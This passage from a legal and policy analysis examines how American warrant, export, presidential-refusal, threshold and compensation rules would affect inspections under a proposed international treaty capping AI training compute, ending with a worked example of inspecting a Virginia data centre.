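American data centres probably do not count as closely regulated businesses today. The Supreme Court named only four such industries in *Patel*, and data centres have no comparable history of supervision. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear power plants, where two federal inspectors are permanently stationed, and to meat producers, which may not slaughter animals unless inspectors are present. These examples show that Congress can make constant inspection a condition of doing business. But neither industry is among the Court's four, so the examples do not settle whether officials could enter a data centre without a warrant or the owner's consent.

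Congress could improve the government's chances by licensing large training runs and setting in advance how often inspectors visit and what they may examine. The government could then argue that a dangerous model threatens the public in a way that a hotel does not, but it would be unwise to rest a treaty on that argument.

An administrative warrant is safer, and would add little work for routine visits. The government could choose data centres from the chip register by a neutral rule and complete most of the affidavit from its own files. However, Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring, with inspectors on site at first, and a warrant with start and finish dates does not suit a permanent presence. A licence could require the owner's consent instead, but this might not be possible if the AI law copied section 102 of the 1998 Act, which forbids the government to demand such consent in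 return for a federal benefit.

A criminal warrant for inspections based on suspicion would be much harder to obtain. Power use and heat can reveal a large cluster, but Ansari notes that inspectors cannot tell AI training from other work, such as climate simulation, by power use alone. No published study shows how often such monitoring raises a false alarm. With only outside evidence, a judge would therefore struggle to find probable cause that a company had broken a training cap. An insider's sworn statement would help greatly, and the MIRI draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

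If the law made it a crime to run an undeclared cluster, chip sales records and satellite images of cooling equipment might be enough for a warrant, because the judge would not need to know what the chips were doing. The law could also copy the US nuclear law of 2006, which allows an administrative warrant on evidence that a company's report is wrong or incomplete.

The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose might also help here. American courts accept inspections made under a neutral plan, and a trigger that applies to every data centre is closer to such a plan than a rival government's accusation is. If unusual readings at one site set off the trigger, a court might still decide that the site is under suspicion and demand stronger evidence.

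Speed is the main argument against requiring a warrant. The MIRI draft gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site, compared with several days under the chemical treaty. During that time, officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. But model weights can leave by cable, so the equivalent of watching a chemical plant's exits would be monitoring the data centre's connection to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record this traffic in a way both sides could trust. The law could require such a device in every large data centre before any dispute arises.

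### Removal: must weights and logs stay in the country?

The case for an American-style export ban is far stronger for model weights than for chemical samples. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training facility. A national law that repeated this rule would not breach the treaty, because every member would have agreed to the rule.

The draft treaty is less clear about copies that a government hands over. The technical staff may request a model's weights. One article bars members from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but another requires the staff to pass everything they receive, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing. It is therefore unclear whether the weights of an American model could reach the Chinese government. An implementing law could reasonably require the owner's consent, though the treaty would be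 a better place to settle the point.

Accredited domestic laboratories could replace export, as Edgewood and Livermore do for chemical samples, but they would have the same weakness when the government is under suspicion. Joint analysis is more promising. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters whose security both sides can confirm. A company could load large amounts of secret data into such a cluster, which would output only a short answer, such as whether the run complied.

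Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre under joint oversight. If the centre were in a third country, a strict export ban would keep American companies from using it. The law would need an exception, or the treaty would have to provide a joint centre in each major AI country.

Instead of a blanket ban like the one on chemical samples, an AI law could distinguish between three kinds of material:

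- weights, which would stay in the country or go only to a jointly secured centre;
- logs, which inspectors would analyse at the site, because Daley warns that even summary records may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments;
- cryptographic fingerprints, which could go abroad freely.

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, but nobody can rebuild the file from it. Inspectors who took one home could use it on a second visit to check whether the company was showing them the same weights. A ban on exporting "any data" would prevent this check while protecting almost no confidential information.

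### Refusal: who decides when a site also does defence work?

A power like the one in section 307, which lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, would cover much more of the AI industry than of the chemical industry. Leading AI companies also sell to the military, and Daley points out that one computing cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A President could therefore find a security reason to close almost any large data centre to inspectors.

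The best argument for such a power is that an inspector checking a training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing and which sites support secret work. But other governments could claim the same power, and in a treaty built around two rivals, Beijing would probably demand whatever Washington kept for itself.

The MIRI draft would make a separate American power to refuse challenge inspections largely unnecessary. These inspections would need the agreement of every member of an executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This reverses the chemical treaty's voting rule, which strongly favours inspection. The two countries with the most advanced AI could therefore refuse the inspections that matter most, while other members would have no veto.

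Building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations would protect secrets at a lower cost. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, recommends this separation. Where the two still share a site, the MIRI draft would rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

If Congress still wanted the President to be able to refuse inspections, it could avoid the main faults of section 307. The law could require the President to name the rooms or machines at risk, offer other evidence of compliance and report each refusal to Congress. A panel of security-cleared judges could review each refusal within days. Presidents would dislike that review, but without it the leader of the government under suspicion would decide whether to admit inspectors.

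### Coverage: what happens below the threshold?

A cap on computing works much like the concentration threshold for chemical mixtures. Both use a simple number as a proxy for danger and leave activity below it largely unexamined. Such limits are necessary because inspectors cannot examine every small experiment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a proposal to inspect only the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets. It also describes how American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the biological weapons treaty for fear of losing such secrets.

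The method of counting can weaken a threshold, as when the 1998 Act lets companies use the lower of two measurements. Chips can calculate at different levels of precision, and the draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, counts either the total number of operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

An AI threshold would also go out of date faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, just above the level at which their treaty requires approval. A year later it would take about 4 × 10²¹, and a company could train it without telling anyone. Their treaty would restrict research to slow this trend, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that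 a developer could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and use the results in a larger, monitored run.

In an emergency, the MIRI draft lets the head of the technical staff change thresholds immediately for 30 days. A country that fixes a number by statute, like the 1998 Act's 80 percent threshold, could therefore quickly be in breach. India lets its government change the figure for mixtures by official notice, an approach that would suit AI better.

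Companies could fairly object to that flexibility, because they spend heavily on data centres and need to know what they may do with them. A foreign official also should not be able to create a new American crime overnight. Congress could require a US agency to adopt each new threshold within 30 days, and exempt companies from criminal penalties for runs that began lawfully. Companies would still have to stop or report those runs, so the exemption would barely weaken the treaty.

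A lower threshold also makes hidden sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips or more, over 600 times the size of the smallest cluster that would have to be registered under the MIRI draft. They also report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total.

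### Secrecy: who pays for stolen weights?

Model weights would probably count as property under *Ruckelshaus*, so a US-style law would require the American government to pay if an inspector leaked them. That seems fair, since the government would have let the inspectors in.

Baker and colleagues describe advanced AI development as a billion-dollar undertaking, so a single theft could cost taxpayers more than the whole inspection programme. The one-year wait before a company may sue for a taking would also be too long, because a model could lose much of its value in that time.

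The 1998 Act's rules of proof would also fit AI badly, because a similar product that appears soon after an inspection counts in the company's favour. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the United States, so a similar rival model might appear within a year even if no inspector leaked anything. The government would then have to prove that there had been no leak.

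Stolen weights offer better evidence because investigators can compare a recovered copy with the original. An exact match would be hard to explain by independent invention, though further training would change the weights and make the comparison less certain. The law could require evidence of copying before the burden of proof shifts to the government, and it could set up a capped fund, with contributions from all treaty members, to pay claims. Companies would still bear some of the risk, especially if a thief kept the weights secret.

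Broad sanctions on inspectors could make them hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and nuclear inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. Few engineers would accept such a pay cut if a court's finding against the United States could also lead to a ten-year freeze on their assets. The law could limit sanctions to people whom a court has found personally responsible for a deliberate leak.

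### A visit to a data centre

Suppose a treaty adopts the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors visit a data centre in Virginia with 2,000 H100 chips. At half their rated speed, the chips can perform about 8.5 × 10²² FLOP a day, or 2.6 × 10²⁴ in 30 days. The company declares that it used 8 × 10²³ FLOP last month to train one model, which took the equivalent of nine days. It says the chips spent the other 21 days answering users' questions with older models.

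The inspectors want to know whether some of that time went into training the new model further. Another 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP would put the model over the cap. The whole cluster could do that much computing in only two and a half days, and it is about an eighth of the computing that supposedly served users.

Under a law with all five American protections, the owner could at first refuse inspectors entry. Because the visit is routine, a judge would soon grant an administrative warrant, unless the President refused the inspection. Once inside, the inspectors would count the chips and check their seals. They would then rerun part of the declared training on a jointly secured cluster at the site, starting from one saved copy of the model to check whether the declared code and data produce the next saved copy. If the two sides disagreed about the result, the inspectors could not send weights or logs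 to a laboratory abroad. American escorts, whose government would be liable for a leak, would keep the inspectors away from any file they did not clearly need.

The exemption for small runs causes the most trouble. Suppose the treaty requires reports above 10²² FLOP, but the law requires them only above 10²³. The company could describe the extra training as three separate runs of 7 × 10²² FLOP each and report none of them. The inspectors would have a correct declaration for the main run but none to compare with the rest of the month's work.

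Under a law without these protections, inspectors enter on the treaty's authority and see records of every run above 10²². They can take fingerprints and, if necessary, encrypted data to a neutral centre abroad. An American court might strike down a law that allowed entry without consent or a warrant, so this version is more realistic in a country like Britain.

The table shows which claims inspectors could verify, assuming the company has kept the records the treaty requires. The judgements are inferences from the chemical record and the state of the technology.

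| Claim | With all five protections | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| The site has 2,000 chips, as declared | Yes, if a judge and the President allow the visit | Yes |
| The declared run used 8 × 10²³ FLOP | Probably, but other states could not check a disputed result abroad | Probably, with a second analysis abroad if needed |
| The weights shown come from that run | Probably, by rerunning parts of it at the site | Probably |
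| The chips did no other training that month | Doubtful, because smaller runs go unreported | Partly, if sensors and logs are reliable |
| Nobody has taken a copy of the weights elsewhere | No | No |
| The company has no secret data centre | No | No |

The result would be worse if the visit followed an accusation, because the government would then need a criminal warrant, which the judge might refuse. Even if the judge granted it, a five-day wait would let the cluster perform another 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 40 percent of the cap. The company could also finish the model and send copies elsewhere. Daley cautions that detection at that point provides information but no warning. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the company to pause training and preserve its logs while the judge decides, with compensation if the suspicion proves unfounded.

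The export ban does less harm in this example than it might in a chemical inspection, because inspectors can do most of the analysis on a jointly secured cluster at the site. If the two sides had not built the cluster before the visit, the inspectors would have to choose between trusting an American laboratory and leaving without an answer.
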